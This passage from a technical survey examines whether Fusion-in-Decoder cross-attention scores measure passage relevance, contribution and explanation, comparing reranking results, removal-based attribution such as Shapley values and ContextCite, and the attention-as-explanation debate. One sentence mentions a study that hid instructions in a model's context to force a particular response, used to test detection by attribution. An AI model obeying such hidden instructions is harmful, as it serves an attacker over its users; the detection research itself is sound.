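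Izacard and colleagues saw no systematic difference and chose the single-passage target, which was more stable than attention and required less computation than removal. A target built from actual removals therefore did not produce a clearly better system than attention did, but this is only weak evidence that attention and removal agree about individual passages. Systems whose retriever stayed fixed during this stage of training averaged 42.2 and 51.1, so no target could do much better than the others.

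### Reordering search results

A more direct test is to sort a list of passages by attention and see whether the relevant ones come first. Xu, Liang and colleagues did this in *Attention-guided Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering* (2021), using FiD readers built on BART, another encoder-decoder model. They reordered the 100 passages that Izacard and Grave's distilled retriever had found for each question and counted a passage as relevant if it contained an answer string. Sorting by attention raised the share of questions with a relevant passage in first place from 50.4% to 66.6% on Natural Questions and from 55.4% to 67.4% on TriviaQA.

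However, Xu and colleagues trained these readers to attend to the answer in the passages as well as to write it. The last decoder layer is trained to attend to the start of the answer string when the reader writes the first answer token, and to the end of the string when it writes the last token. A passage's score is the product of the attention it receives at these two steps. Training and testing both relied on answer strings, so the figures measure how well attention can learn to find such strings, not how well it ranks passages without special training.

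In another experiment, Xu and colleagues tested ordinary readers. They copied the answer from the place where attention was highest and compared it with the answer that the reader wrote. On the Natural Questions test set, the smaller reader scored 48.0 EM with its written answers and 41.6 with the copied ones. The larger reader scored 52.6 with its written answers but only 35.2 with the copied ones, so its attention was a worse guide to the answer, at least in the last layer. Xu and colleagues suggest that a deeper model relies less on lining up its output with the text. With the additional training, the larger reader's copied answers reached 50.0.

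They also found that training attention on every occurrence of the answer string worked worse than using only the first. They attribute this to noise, such as occurrences in the wrong context, as in the Ada Lovelace example.

Tamber and colleagues provide the best evidence for attention without such training. Their method, LiT5-Score, trains FiD readers to answer questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with no relevance labels, then uses the attention scores to reorder the top 100 BM25 passages on other test collections. Four of these collections come from TREC, an evaluation program for search systems in which human assessors grade the passages, so a passage gets no credit for containing an answer string by chance.

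The table gives nDCG@10, which is 1 when the ten best passages come first in the right order and falls as they move down the list. MonoT5 is a T5 model trained on relevance labels. LiT5-Distill, Tamber and colleagues' other system, was trained on rankings generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Ranking | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.480 | 0.446 | 0.269 |
| LiT5-Score, 220 million parameters | 0.689 | 0.662 | 0.615 | 0.430 |
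| LiT5-Score, 770 million | 0.720 | 0.678 | 0.674 | 0.475 |
| LiT5-Score, 3 billion | 0.700 | 0.657 | 0.666 | 0.469 |
| MonoT5, 3 billion | 0.718 | 0.689 | – | – |
| LiT5-Distill, 770 million | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.665 | 0.506 |

Attention from the middle-sized reader ranks passages about as well as a larger model trained on labels does, and usually only slightly worse than LiT5-Distill. This strongly supports the score as a measure of relevance, because the readers were not trained to rank and the assessors graded the passages independently of the readers' behavior.

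As with Xu and colleagues' readers, a bigger model does not always have more useful attention. The largest reader did worse than the middle one on all four collections. A second pass through the training data lowered its 2019 result further, from 0.700 to 0.676, and Tamber and colleagues suspect overfitting. But on a separate group of question-answering collections, the largest reader was the best of the three, averaging 57.7 on a 100-point scale, compared with 55.3 for the middle one and 46.5 for BM25.

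The score also depends on what the reader was trained to output. Park, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Fusion-in-Decoder for Multi-Granularity Ranking*, gave a FiD model the passages of a single document and trained it to output "true" if the document was relevant to the query and "false" if not. The model became good at judging documents, but ranking the passages within a relevant document by its cross-attention gave an nDCG@10 of only 0.426, compared with 0.786 for BM25.

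Park and colleagues' conclusion that decoder cross-attention does not suit passage ranking is too broad, given Tamber and colleagues' results. A reader that has to write a birthplace needs to find the passage containing it, while a model that only has to write "true" can combine weak evidence from the whole document. Passages from one document also cover much the same subject, which makes them harder to tell apart. Still, Park and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can do its task well while its attention ranks passages badly.

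Recent work on decoder-only models scores each passage in the prompt by the attention it receives from the question's tokens. In *ReAttn* (Tian, Mo and colleagues, 2026), averaging all heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a mean nDCG@10 of 48.5 out of 100 across eleven collections, compared with 38.4 for BM25 and 50.0 for a selected set of heads. The gap between all heads and selected heads can be much larger. In *HeadRank* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), averaging all heads of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model barely beat BM25, at 40.1 to 38.8, while heads selected and trained for ranking reached 46.7.

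They attribute part of the problem to the nearly identical scores that documents in the middle of a long list receive. Any part of this effect that comes from position should not occur in FiD, but a plain average over heads could hide a good signal there too.

### When training on attention fails

In *Unveiling the Magic*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2024) studied when attention makes a good training target. Their reader was Falcon-1b, a decoder-only model, so they used self-attention instead of cross-attention, weighted by the length of the value vectors as in *Atlas*. The retriever supplied five passages per question. Before training, it found an answer string for 39.1% of questions in Natural Questions.

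In one run, training the original Falcon model and the retriever together cut the figure to 3.0%. In another, training the reader to answer questions with the retriever fixed, and then training the retriever on the reader's attention, raised it to 64.5%. On TriviaQA, the figure fell from 51.6% to 2.2% in the first run and rose to 64.3% in the second.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the reader. This is plausible, since a model that has not learned to use passages is unlikely to attend to the right ones. The reader in the failed run still reached 27.2 EM with almost no answers in its passages, so it must have answered largely from memory. But the two runs also differed in other ways. On Natural Questions, the failed run lasted 160,000 steps, while the successful one trained the retriever for only 6,000 steps at a twentieth of the learning rate. With fewer steps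 and a lower learning rate, the first run might not have destroyed the retriever. A bad retriever also gives the reader worse passages to learn from, so a small early error could grow.

Li and colleagues then averaged the attention scores of the 5% of tokens closest in meaning to the answer. On Natural Questions, the average was 0.039 before the reader was trained, 0.052 after, and 0.066 after the retriever was trained. In the failed run, it dropped to 0.017, while attention to tokens resembling the question's nouns rose from 0.024 to 0.039. Some of the drop in attention to answer-like tokens is probably a result of the collapse rather than its cause, because passages without the answer contain few such tokens.

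They propose these averages, along with the correlation between attention and similarity, as warning signs for developers. Only the average attention to answer-like tokens carried over in their test of *Atlas*, which uses the FiD design. Measuring this average requires knowing the correct answer, so it can help during training but not when a user asks a new question.

### Passages that only look related

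Readers trained in the usual way also attend to the wrong passages. Tian and colleagues describe a lexical bias in decoder-only models, which give an irrelevant document a high score because it repeats words from the query. Asai and colleagues describe FiD readers that take wrong answers from passages that share many words with the question. They also found that FiD often draws its answers from passages the retriever ranked highly, even when these are not the right evidence. FiD does not receive the ranks, so the retriever and the reader probably favor some of the same features of the text. If so, training the retriever on the reader's attention would not remove that bias and might strengthen it.

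Wang, Yu and Zhang give an example in which the question was about Disney's Art of Animation Resort, a hotel. One of the hundred passages was about the hotel, but many were about an attraction called the Art of Disney Animation. FiD answered "March 16, 2002", a date from the passages about the attraction.

To see how common this is, they compared the average cross-attention on passages with and without an answer string. On Natural Questions, the large FiD reader gave passages with the answer 3.82 times as much attention as the others. On TriviaQA, the ratio was 2.17. These ratios compare averages per passage, so passages without the answer can still get most of the total attention, because they usually outnumber those with it. If attention is a share of a fixed total and ten passages in a hundred contain the answer, a ratio of 3.82 gives those ten about 30% of it. If only one does, as in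 the Disney example, it gets less than 4%.

Their system, RFiD, adds a classifier that predicts from each passage's encoding whether the passage contains an answer. Depending on the prediction, it attaches one of two learned vectors to the passage, which the decoder can attend to along with the text. For the large reader, the attention ratio rose to 4.41 on Natural Questions and 2.52 on TriviaQA. EM rose from 52.8 to 54.3 on Natural Questions and from 71.9 to 72.6 on TriviaQA. RFiD also answered the Disney question correctly.

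The higher ratio is expected because the classifier learned from the same answer strings that define the ratio. The ratio is also a poor predictor of the gain in accuracy. On Natural Questions, it rose by about 0.6 for both the base and the large reader, but EM rose by only about half a point for the base reader and by 1.5 for the large one. Wang, Yu and Zhang trained each model with a single random seed, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. Asai and colleagues used a similar method, training a base-size reader to predict which passages hold real evidence while it learned to answer. Their gain on Natural Questions was 1.5 points, from 48.3 to 49.8. Both results suggest that ordinary FiD training leaves some but not much room for better judgments of relevance.

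High attention to the passages about the Disney attraction is an error if the scores are used to train a retriever, because the retriever would learn to fetch more of them. But the same attention may be correct as an explanation of why the reader answered "March 16, 2002", since the date came from those passages. A perfect relevance score would rank the passage about the hotel first and so give the wrong source for the reader's answer. Relevance and contribution (how much the reader's actual output depends on a passage) differ most clearly when the reader is wrong, which is also when a developer most needs to know why it gave its answer.

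Attention can also pick out the relevant passage when the reader answers from memory. Xu and colleagues give an example in which a reader was asked how many Cracker Barrel restaurants there are in the United States. The retrieved passage gave the number as 645, and the reader's attention was on that figure. But the same question had appeared in the training data with an older answer, 639, and Xu and colleagues present the reader's output as a case of memorized, outdated information. The attention was on the relevant figure, but a developer who took that figure as the source of the answer would conclude that the reader had miscopied it, when the reader had more likely relied on its memory instead of the passage.

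## Contribution: what it means for an answer to depend on a passage

In the Disney example, the reader answered with a date from passages about the wrong attraction. To find out whether the answer depended on one of those passages, a developer has to change the list of passages and see what happens to the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of attribution contributive and distinguishes it from corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support a statement. If a model misreads a passage, a contributive method should find that passage, while a corroborative method may find nothing because no passage supports the error.

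### Measures based on removing passages

Let $D$ be the set of $n$ retrieved passages and $y$ the answer that the reader wrote from all of them. For any subset $S$ of the passages, let

$$U(S) = \log P(y \mid q, S)$$

be the log-probability of that same answer when the reader has only the passages in $S$. The reader doesn't have to write a new answer to get this number. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, feed the tokens of the original answer to the model one by one and add up the log-probability of each.

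Two simple measures compare $U$ for two lists of passages:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(p) = U(D) - U(D \setminus \{p\}), \qquad \mathrm{Alone}(p) = U(\{p\}) - U(\varnothing)$$

The leave-one-out effect (LOO) is the drop in $U$ from removing passage $p$ and keeping all the others. The other measure is the gain in $U$ from having $p$ as the only passage, relative to the no-passage baseline $U(\varnothing)$. In FiD, the question reaches the decoder only through the passages' inputs, so removing every passage also removes the question. To compute $U(\varnothing)$, a developer has to give the reader an input that contains the question but no passage text.

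The single-passage and removal targets in *Atlas* closely resemble these formulas. Izacard and colleagues leave out $U(D)$ and $U(\varnothing)$, which are the same for every passage and don't affect the ranking. More importantly, they use the correct answer instead of the reader's own. Their scores therefore show which passages help the reader to be right, which doesn't explain why it gave a wrong answer. They also point out that leave-one-out stays close to the reader's training, since the reader still receives all but one of its usual number of passages. A single passage is an unusual input for a reader trained on many.

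Shapley values, which come from game theory, cover the cases in between. Suppose the passages join the list one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of $p$ is the average change in $U$ at the moment $p$ joins:

$$\phi(p) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{p\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[U(S \cup \{p\}) - U(S)\big]$$

For any $U$, the exact Shapley values of all passages add up to $U(D) - U(\varnothing)$, the total effect of having passages. This holds even when passages interact, so Nematov and colleagues are too pessimistic about this property when they write that Shapley's guarantees generally fail for retrieved documents because the documents interact. Interaction does prevent a developer from predicting the effect of removing several passages by adding up their values.

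The Banzhaf value averages the same differences but gives every subset equal weight:

$$\beta(p) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{p\}} \big[U(S \cup \{p\}) - U(S)\big]$$

With a hundred passages, nearly all subsets contain between 35 and 65 of them, so the Banzhaf value mostly measures what a passage adds to a subset containing about half the passages. The Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight, from empty to full.

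*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) adapts both values to written answers. It uses probabilities instead of their logarithms, keeps a separate score for each answer the reader might write, and counts only increases in an answer's probability. It also tries a version of the Banzhaf value that includes each of the other passages with a probability of 10% instead of 50%.

Calculating exact values requires computing $U$ for every subset of the passages. Ten passages have 1,024 subsets, which Nematov and colleagues could evaluate in full, but a hundred passages have about $10^{30}$. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) also limits the exact calculation to small numbers of documents. For longer lists, researchers estimate the values by sampling random orders or subsets.

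ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, fits a simple model to such a sample. It draws random subsets in which each source is present or absent with equal probability, computes the probability of the original response for each subset, and fits a linear formula to the log-odds:

$$\log \frac{P(y \mid q, S)}{1 - P(y \mid q, S)} \;\approx\; b + \sum_{p \in S} w_p$$

The weight $w_p$ is the score of source $p$. Log-odds suit a linear formula because they can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one of their examples, 32 random subsets were enough to fit the weights for a context of 98 sentences.

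The ContextCite paper tested its method on the decoder-only models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. It measured how well the scores predicted the effects of removing new random sets of sources, and how far the response's probability fell without the top-scoring sources. With 32 subsets of the sources, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and plain averages of attention on all three benchmarks. Averaged attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi.

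ContextCite is also closely related to the Banzhaf value. It includes or removes each source independently of the others, so a source's best-fitting weight is the average log-odds with the source minus the average without it. This difference is the source's Banzhaf value for the log-odds, apart from sampling error and LASSO's shrinkage.

### Exact removal in FiD

All these measures take less computation in FiD. To remove a passage, a program can set the cross-attention logits of its tokens to minus infinity in every head and layer. Those tokens then get zero weight, and the softmax divides the total among the other tokens exactly as if the masked rows of $X$ did not exist. Because the encoder processes each passage separately and passage order has no effect, masking a passage gives the same result as deleting it.

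Enouen and colleagues encode the passages once per question and change only the cross-attention for each subset. The encoder then processes a hundred inputs instead of 10,000 when they compute the leave-one-out effects of a hundred passages, and only the decoder runs again for each removal. The saved memory also lets them run the decoder on many subsets in parallel, which cuts the time for a sampled Shapley calculation from minutes to seconds.

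Masking removes a whole passage exactly, but masking a single word's row leaves information about that word in its neighbors' vectors. Removing the word completely requires encoding the passage again without it.

Exact removal still doesn't guarantee a realistic test. A reader trained on a hundred passages has probably adapted to that number, so its behavior with three may not reveal much about its behavior with a hundred. Leave-one-out is the safest measure in this respect because it removes only one passage, while Shapley values give lists of three as much total weight as lists of ninety-seven.

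### What removal does to one attention head

Simple algebra shows how the effect of removing a passage depends on attention. The derivation for a whole passage is new here and extends a known formula for single tokens. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) uses that formula to decide which parts of a long prompt a language model can drop from memory, and *CAOTE* (2025) contains an earlier proof.

Let $v_j$ now stand for a token's value vector after multiplication by $W_O$. In one head, let $a$ be the total weight of passage $p$ and $v$ the weighted mean of its value vectors:

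$$a = \sum_{j \in T_p} \tilde{\alpha}_j, \qquad v = \frac{1}{a} \sum_{j \in T_p} \tilde{\alpha}_j\, v_j$$

If $r$ is the weighted mean of the value vectors of all other tokens, the head's output is

$$o = a\,v + (1-a)\,r$$

Removing the passage deletes the term $a\,v$. The softmax then divides the remaining weights by $1-a$, so that they add up to one again. The new output is $r = (o - a v)/(1-a)$, and the change is

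$$r - o \;=\; \frac{a\,(o - v)}{1 - a} \;=\; a\,(r - v)$$

The last form gives the change as the passage's weight times the difference between the other passages' mean value and its own.

If no value vector is longer than some limit $B$, then neither $r$ nor $v$ is longer than $B$, and the change is at most $2aB$. A small weight therefore limits a passage's effect on that head's output. For example, a passage with 1% of the weight can move the output by at most $0.02B$.

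A passage with a large weight can have less effect on the output than one with a small weight. Suppose the values are single numbers between −1 and 1. A passage with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 1 has no effect if the other passages also average 1. But a passage with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1 has an effect if the others average −1, because removing it moves the output from −0.8 to −1.

The limit on the length of the values is essential. *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (2026) proves that, without such a limit, a system that discards tokens before looking at their values cannot reliably estimate the size of the error from what it keeps, because the discarded values could have been arbitrarily large. T5 has such a limit because it rescales the encoder's final vectors before the decoder reads them. The limit may still be loose, and *CAOTE* shows with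 a small example that taking the values into account can change which token is best to drop.

The formula also shows that the *Atlas* score, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector, misses part of the effect of removing a passage. The product bounds the length of $a\,v$, the vector the passage adds, but removal also redistributes the passage's weight among the other tokens. Suppose a passage takes 80% of a head's attention and its value vectors are close to zero. Its *Atlas* score in that head is also close to zero, but removing it makes the head's output about five times as long. A bound on the effect of removal must therefore include the weight as well as the product.

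### From one head to a passage score

The derivation assumes that the query and the other tokens' logits stay the same. This holds exactly in the first decoder layer at the first answer position, where the query is the same for every question. The limit is weaker for a score that averages over the whole decoder, for several reasons.

Averaging attention across heads can hide the attention of a single head. The base model has 144 heads, so a passage that receives all the attention of one head and none from the others has an average share of 0.0069, which is less than the 0.01 it would have if attention were spread evenly over a hundred passages. If that one head copies the answer, the passage determines the answer despite its low score.

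Removing a passage also changes the queries of later layers, and the feed-forward networks can amplify the difference. The total change is still limited after 12 layers, but the limit is probably far too loose to be useful for most passages. Even a small change in the final output can change the answer if two candidates have nearly equal probabilities.

The usual score also covers only the first answer position. A passage that matters for the second word of a name may receive little attention when the reader generates the first word.

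An extremely small average is more informative. If a passage's average share is one in a million, no head gave it more than 144 in a million at that position. If the same holds at every answer position, removing the passage should rarely change the answer.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) addresses the differences between heads. In one of its examples, a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attended to the three distances in the text while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. The paper's method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient instead of assuming that all heads matter equally, and scores a source by the weighted sum of the attention it receives. It learns the coefficients by randomly removing sources from a set of training examples, so scoring a new answer requires no removals. The score is still a sum over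 sources, so it cannot represent the interactions in the test cases below.

A low mean logit does not limit how much removing a passage can change the output of even a single head. Suppose each of a hundred passages has 100 tokens. In ninety-nine of them, every token has a logit of 0. In the hundredth, one token has a logit of 10 and the other 99 have a logit of −1. The hundredth passage has the lowest mean logit, at −0.89, but it receives 69% of the attention. Izacard and Grave's score would rank it last, although removing it could change the head's output more than removing any other passage.

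### Four cases with small numbers

The measures agree when one passage supplies the answer and nothing else does. They disagree in four common situations. The table gives invented probabilities of the reader's answer for each combination of two passages, assuming other passages have no effect.

| Case | First passage | Second passage | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
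| Repeated answer | States the answer | States the answer | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Known answer | States the answer | Irrelevant | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Wrong answer | Misleads | Holds the right answer | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Two-step question | Bridge | States the answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The next table applies the formulas to the probabilities instead of their logarithms, to keep the numbers readable. With two passages, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal, and a linear surrogate fitted to these probabilities without LASSO has those values as its weights. The last column is a prediction, since these probabilities don't determine attention.

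| Case | Passage | Leave-one-out | Alone | Shapley, Banzhaf | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answer | Each copy | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | High, split between the copies |
| Known answer | States the answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | High |
| Wrong answer | Misleads | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | High |
| Wrong answer | Holds the right answer | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.15 | Possibly high |
| Two-step question | Bridge | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | Moderate, mostly in early layers |
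| Two-step question | States the answer | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 | High |

### Two passages that state the same answer

Leave-one-out gives both copies a score of zero, although removing both lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.10. The zeros are correct because neither copy is necessary, but the answer still depends on having at least one of them. The alone measure credits each copy with the full 0.80, and the Shapley value gives each 0.40. Attention also treats the copies equally if the two inputs are identical, because their encodings are then the same and receive equal weights in every head.

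With more copies, the averages differ. Five copies have a Shapley value of 0.16 each, which still adds up to 0.80. Their Banzhaf value is only 0.05 each, because a random half of the list almost always contains another copy. Enouen and colleagues' 10% version gives each copy 0.52, because most of its lists contain no other copy. A FiD reader's hundred passages may well include five that state the answer to an easy question. ContextCite also removes half the sources on average, so it could give each of those five very little credit.

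The linear formula also fits this case poorly. For two copies, the best fit predicts a probability of 0.3 with neither passage, 0.7 with one and 1.1 with both. Each prediction is off by 0.2, and the last is impossible because it exceeds 1.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how much repetition matters in long documents with text, tables and charts. For questions whose answer depended on a repeated fact, they masked the location that the benchmark lists as evidence, then every location that states the fact. Across four models, 41% to 56% of initially correct answers stayed correct after the first mask but not the second. When they ran ContextCite on one of the models, the listed location received about a third of the score it would get if the fact were not repeated, and all the copies together received about the full score.

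They mask all copies of a fact together to test whether an answer depends on it. In FiD, this takes no more computation than masking one passage, but someone has to find the copies first. Their detector found only about half of the pages with copies.

Masking also cannot show which copy of a fact the model read, as Yuan and colleagues point out. Attention could help. If two passages state the same fact in different words and one receives nearly all the attention in the heads that copy the answer, the reader probably took the answer from that one. A removal test would miss this, because the reader would use the other passage once the first was removed.

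When passages are given in a prompt, their order can also affect how much credit each one gets. Nematov and colleagues found that the first of two near-duplicates got more credit, and that swapping them swapped the credit. This cannot happen in FiD, where passage order has no effect.

### An answer the reader already knows

When the reader can produce the answer from its parametric memory, the passage raises the answer's probability only from 0.85 to 0.95, so all the removal measures give a small effect of 0.10. The passage that states the answer will probably still get a large share of the attention, because the weights add up to one even when the reader could have answered without the passages.

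The alone measure has a similar weakness when it doesn't subtract $U(\varnothing)$, as in *Atlas*. It gives the useful passage a score of 0.95 and the irrelevant one 0.85. This ranks them correctly, but the irrelevant passage's score comes entirely from the model's memory.

The passage's score relative to each copy in the previous case depends heavily on the scale. It is a quarter as large with probabilities (0.10 against 0.40), a tenth as large with log-probabilities, and more than half as large with ContextCite's log-odds, because log-odds magnify differences between probabilities close to 1. Scores from different scales, or from different questions, are therefore hard to compare.

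A small removal effect doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. Memory works like a second copy of the passage, one that nobody can mask. The reader may copy from the passage when it is there and fall back on memory when it is not. To tell these apart, Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, change the passage instead of removing it. They replace the true answer in the text with a false one and compute

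$$\mathrm{TE} = Y_{\text{changed}} - Y_{\text{original}}, \qquad Y = \log \frac{P(\text{false answer})}{P(\text{true answer})}$$

This total effect is large if the reader copies from the passage and small if it relies on memory. When *Atlas* was asked for the capital of Sweden and given a sentence about Stockholm becoming the capital in 1634, it answered "Stockholm" with a probability of 0.84. When "Milan" replaced "Stockholm" in the sentence, it answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.95.

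Farahani and Johansson kept only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the passage. Removing the passage would therefore have left all these answers correct, including those that the model had copied. Substitution reveals the copying, and in FiD it requires re-encoding only the changed passage. But the result depends on the wording. When the sentence read that Milan had been "the capital" since 1634, without mentioning Sweden, the model answered "Stockholm" again.

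### A passage that misleads

A passage that leads the reader to a wrong answer gets a high score for that answer, between 0.60 and 0.70, on every removal measure. The passage with the right answer gets a negative score because it makes the wrong answer less likely.

The sign of a passage's effect depends on which answer the developer measures. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.90 when the reader is given only the good passage, and 0.30 when it is also given the misleading one. The misleading passage then has a leave-one-out effect of −0.60 on the right answer. A developer who wants to explain the error should measure effects on the reader's own answer, while one who wants to train a retriever should use the correct answer. Enouen and colleagues score each answer separately, which serves both purposes, but their scores count only increases, so they don't show that one passage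 counteracted the other.

Attention weights are never negative, and the same weights apply to both answers. If the misleading passage gets 50% of the attention and the good one 30%, we can tell that the reader drew on both, but not which answer each passage pushed the reader toward. That depends on the direction of $r - v$ and on how the later layers process it.

Deliberate attacks are an extreme version of this case. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in a context to make the model give a particular response, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. They also gave a model the top-ranked sources for its own answer and asked whether those sources supported the answer. The model judged its answers more accurately this way than with the whole context, so comparing contribution with support can help catch errors.

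### A two-step question

Suppose the question asks where the director of a certain film was born. The bridge passage names the director, and the answer passage gives the director's birthplace. The alone measure gives the bridge passage zero, since a name by itself doesn't make any birthplace more likely. Leave-one-out gives it 0.50. The two leave-one-out effects add up to 1.30, more than the 0.80 that the passages contribute together, because both effects include the gain that requires both passages. The Shapley value avoids this double counting and gives the bridge passage 0.25 and the answer passage 0.55.

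The answer passage scores higher because it contains a birthplace, which is what the question asks for, so the reader can partly guess the answer from that passage alone. If guessing were impossible, so that the second passage alone left the probability at 0.10, both passages would have a Shapley value of 0.40.

Nematov and colleagues found the same imbalance in three decoder-only models, using 20 questions about invented worlds. Every method they tested gave the document with the direct answer much more credit than the bridge, in either order. They consider this a failure because answering the question requires both documents, but a model may not need both. One question asks for the salary of the most popular actor on a fictional planet, and one document gives the salary of an actor called Lyra Vael. Neither of the two irrelevant documents they print mentions another salary, so a model could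 guess correctly without knowing who the most popular actor is. If it did, a lower score for the bridge would accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

A FiD decoder probably reads the director's name in earlier layers and uses it to find the birthplace in later ones. A score from the last layer alone, like the one in ReAtt, could therefore miss almost all of the contribution of the passage that names the director.

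## Explanation: the dispute over attention and how it applies here

A system that shows users the highest-scoring passage as the source of its answer uses the passage score as an explanation. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention can explain what a model does. Most early experiments used small recurrent networks that classify text, so each argument needs checking before it is applied to a FiD reader.

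### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls on researchers to distinguish between the qualities they want from an explanation. It focuses on faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what caused the model's output, rather than plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person.

An explanation can have either quality without the other. In the Cracker Barrel example, highlighting the retrieved figure looks right, but the reader probably answered from memory. In the Disney example, highlighting passages about the wrong attraction looks like a mistake, but the reader's wrong date came from those passages.

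*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) defines a faithfulness metric as a function $\mathcal{F}(x, y, \varepsilon, M)$ of the input, the output, the explanation and the model. A person can judge an explanation's plausibility from the first three alone, so the fact that users find a highlighted passage convincing is no evidence that the reader used it.

User trust is a separate matter from faithfulness, since a faithful explanation of an unreliable model should lower trust. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether attention-based explanations made people trust and rely on a model more, using tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance. They concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation, but their result has little bearing on whether attention is faithful.

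Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for grading faithfulness by degree, because an all-or-nothing standard may be unrealistic. Grading by degree makes more sense for a passage score too, since an average of 36,000 logits can't reproduce the reader's whole computation but could still identify the main source of most answers.

### Attention and other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance. Their main models read a text with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, so each word's vector can carry information from all the others. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

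For each text, they compared the attention weights with the gradient (how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input) and with the change in the prediction after removing the word. Across their datasets, the mean Kendall's tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and removal.

They also trained models that encode each word on its own. The table shows the question-answering tasks, which are closest to FiD's. The first task is to fill in a name missing from a statement about a CNN news article, and the others use short artificial stories.

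| Task | Gradients, recurrent encoder | Removal, recurrent encoder | Gradients, word-by-word encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Stories, one supporting fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Stories, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Stories, three supporting facts | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

Kendall's tau gives the order of unimportant words as much weight as the order of important ones, which could lower all these figures. Jain and Wallace reply that gradients and removal agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, although unimportant words affect that comparison too. They suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the weaker agreement with attention, because it spreads information from each word over the others before attention is computed. The last column supports this, but the word-by-word models were also much worse at answering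 the questions, so the two kinds of model differ in more than whether they mix information between words.

### Removing the items with the most attention

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard, asking only whether the weights rank the importance of the vectors the attention layer receives, regardless of what the encoder did to them earlier. To remove an item, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to one. Masking a passage in FiD does the same in every head.

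Serrano and Smith's models classified reviews by rating and questions by topic. Some attended to whole sentences, and the average document had between 4 and 16 sentences, depending on the dataset. Testing attention to sentences is closer to ranking passages than testing attention to single words. For the recurrent version of these models, they removed the sentence with the highest weight and, separately, a random one. In 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the predicted class. When only one removal changed the class, it was usually the removal of the highest-weight sentence.

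They then removed items in order of attention, highest first, until the predicted class changed, and repeated this with items ranked by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In ten of these 16 models, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the documents.

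If removing the sentence with the most attention leaves the decision unchanged, that is weak evidence against attention, because other sentences may make the same point. A reviewer may complain about a film in five sentences, just as five passages may state the same answer. The comparison with gradients is stronger evidence, because repetition affects both the attention order and the gradient order. The gradient for a weight depends on the direction of the item's vector, and therefore on which class the item favors. The weight itself lacks this information. FiD's cross-attention weights lack it too, so this objection applies fully to them.

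Serrano and Smith also varied how far the encoder mixes words. Decisions changed after fewer removals in models that mixed only neighboring words than in recurrent models, and after fewer still in models with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients, or better. Multiplying the two often gave a better ranking than either alone.

### Mixing within passages and between them

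FiD's encoder mixes information between words only within each passage's own input. For example, it may copy information about London into the vector for "born" in "Ada Lovelace was born in London". Attention to "born" is then a misleading score for that word, but the passage's total stays correct because both words belong to the passage. The objection about mixing therefore applies to FiD's token scores but not to its passage totals.

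This addresses only one reason for doubting attention. The word-by-word models had no mixing, yet their correlation on the CNN articles was only 0.48. Also, a passage total shows where a head's information came from, but not why the head attended there. In a two-step question, the decoder may attend to the passage with the birthplace only because another passage supplied the director's name.

The argument fails for FiE, whose encoder passes information between passages. Kedia and colleagues estimated how much with attention rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers as if each layer only averaged its inputs. Other passages received 46% of a given passage's rollout mass in the base model and 69% in the large model. That share is zero in FiD, whose encoder processes each passage separately.

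FiE copies its answers from the text and has no decoder, so it has no cross-attention to score. But if a decoder read the output of such an encoder, the decoder's passage totals would be as unreliable as FiD's token scores. The percentages are also built from attention weights, so they only roughly estimate how much information moves.

### Different weights, same prediction

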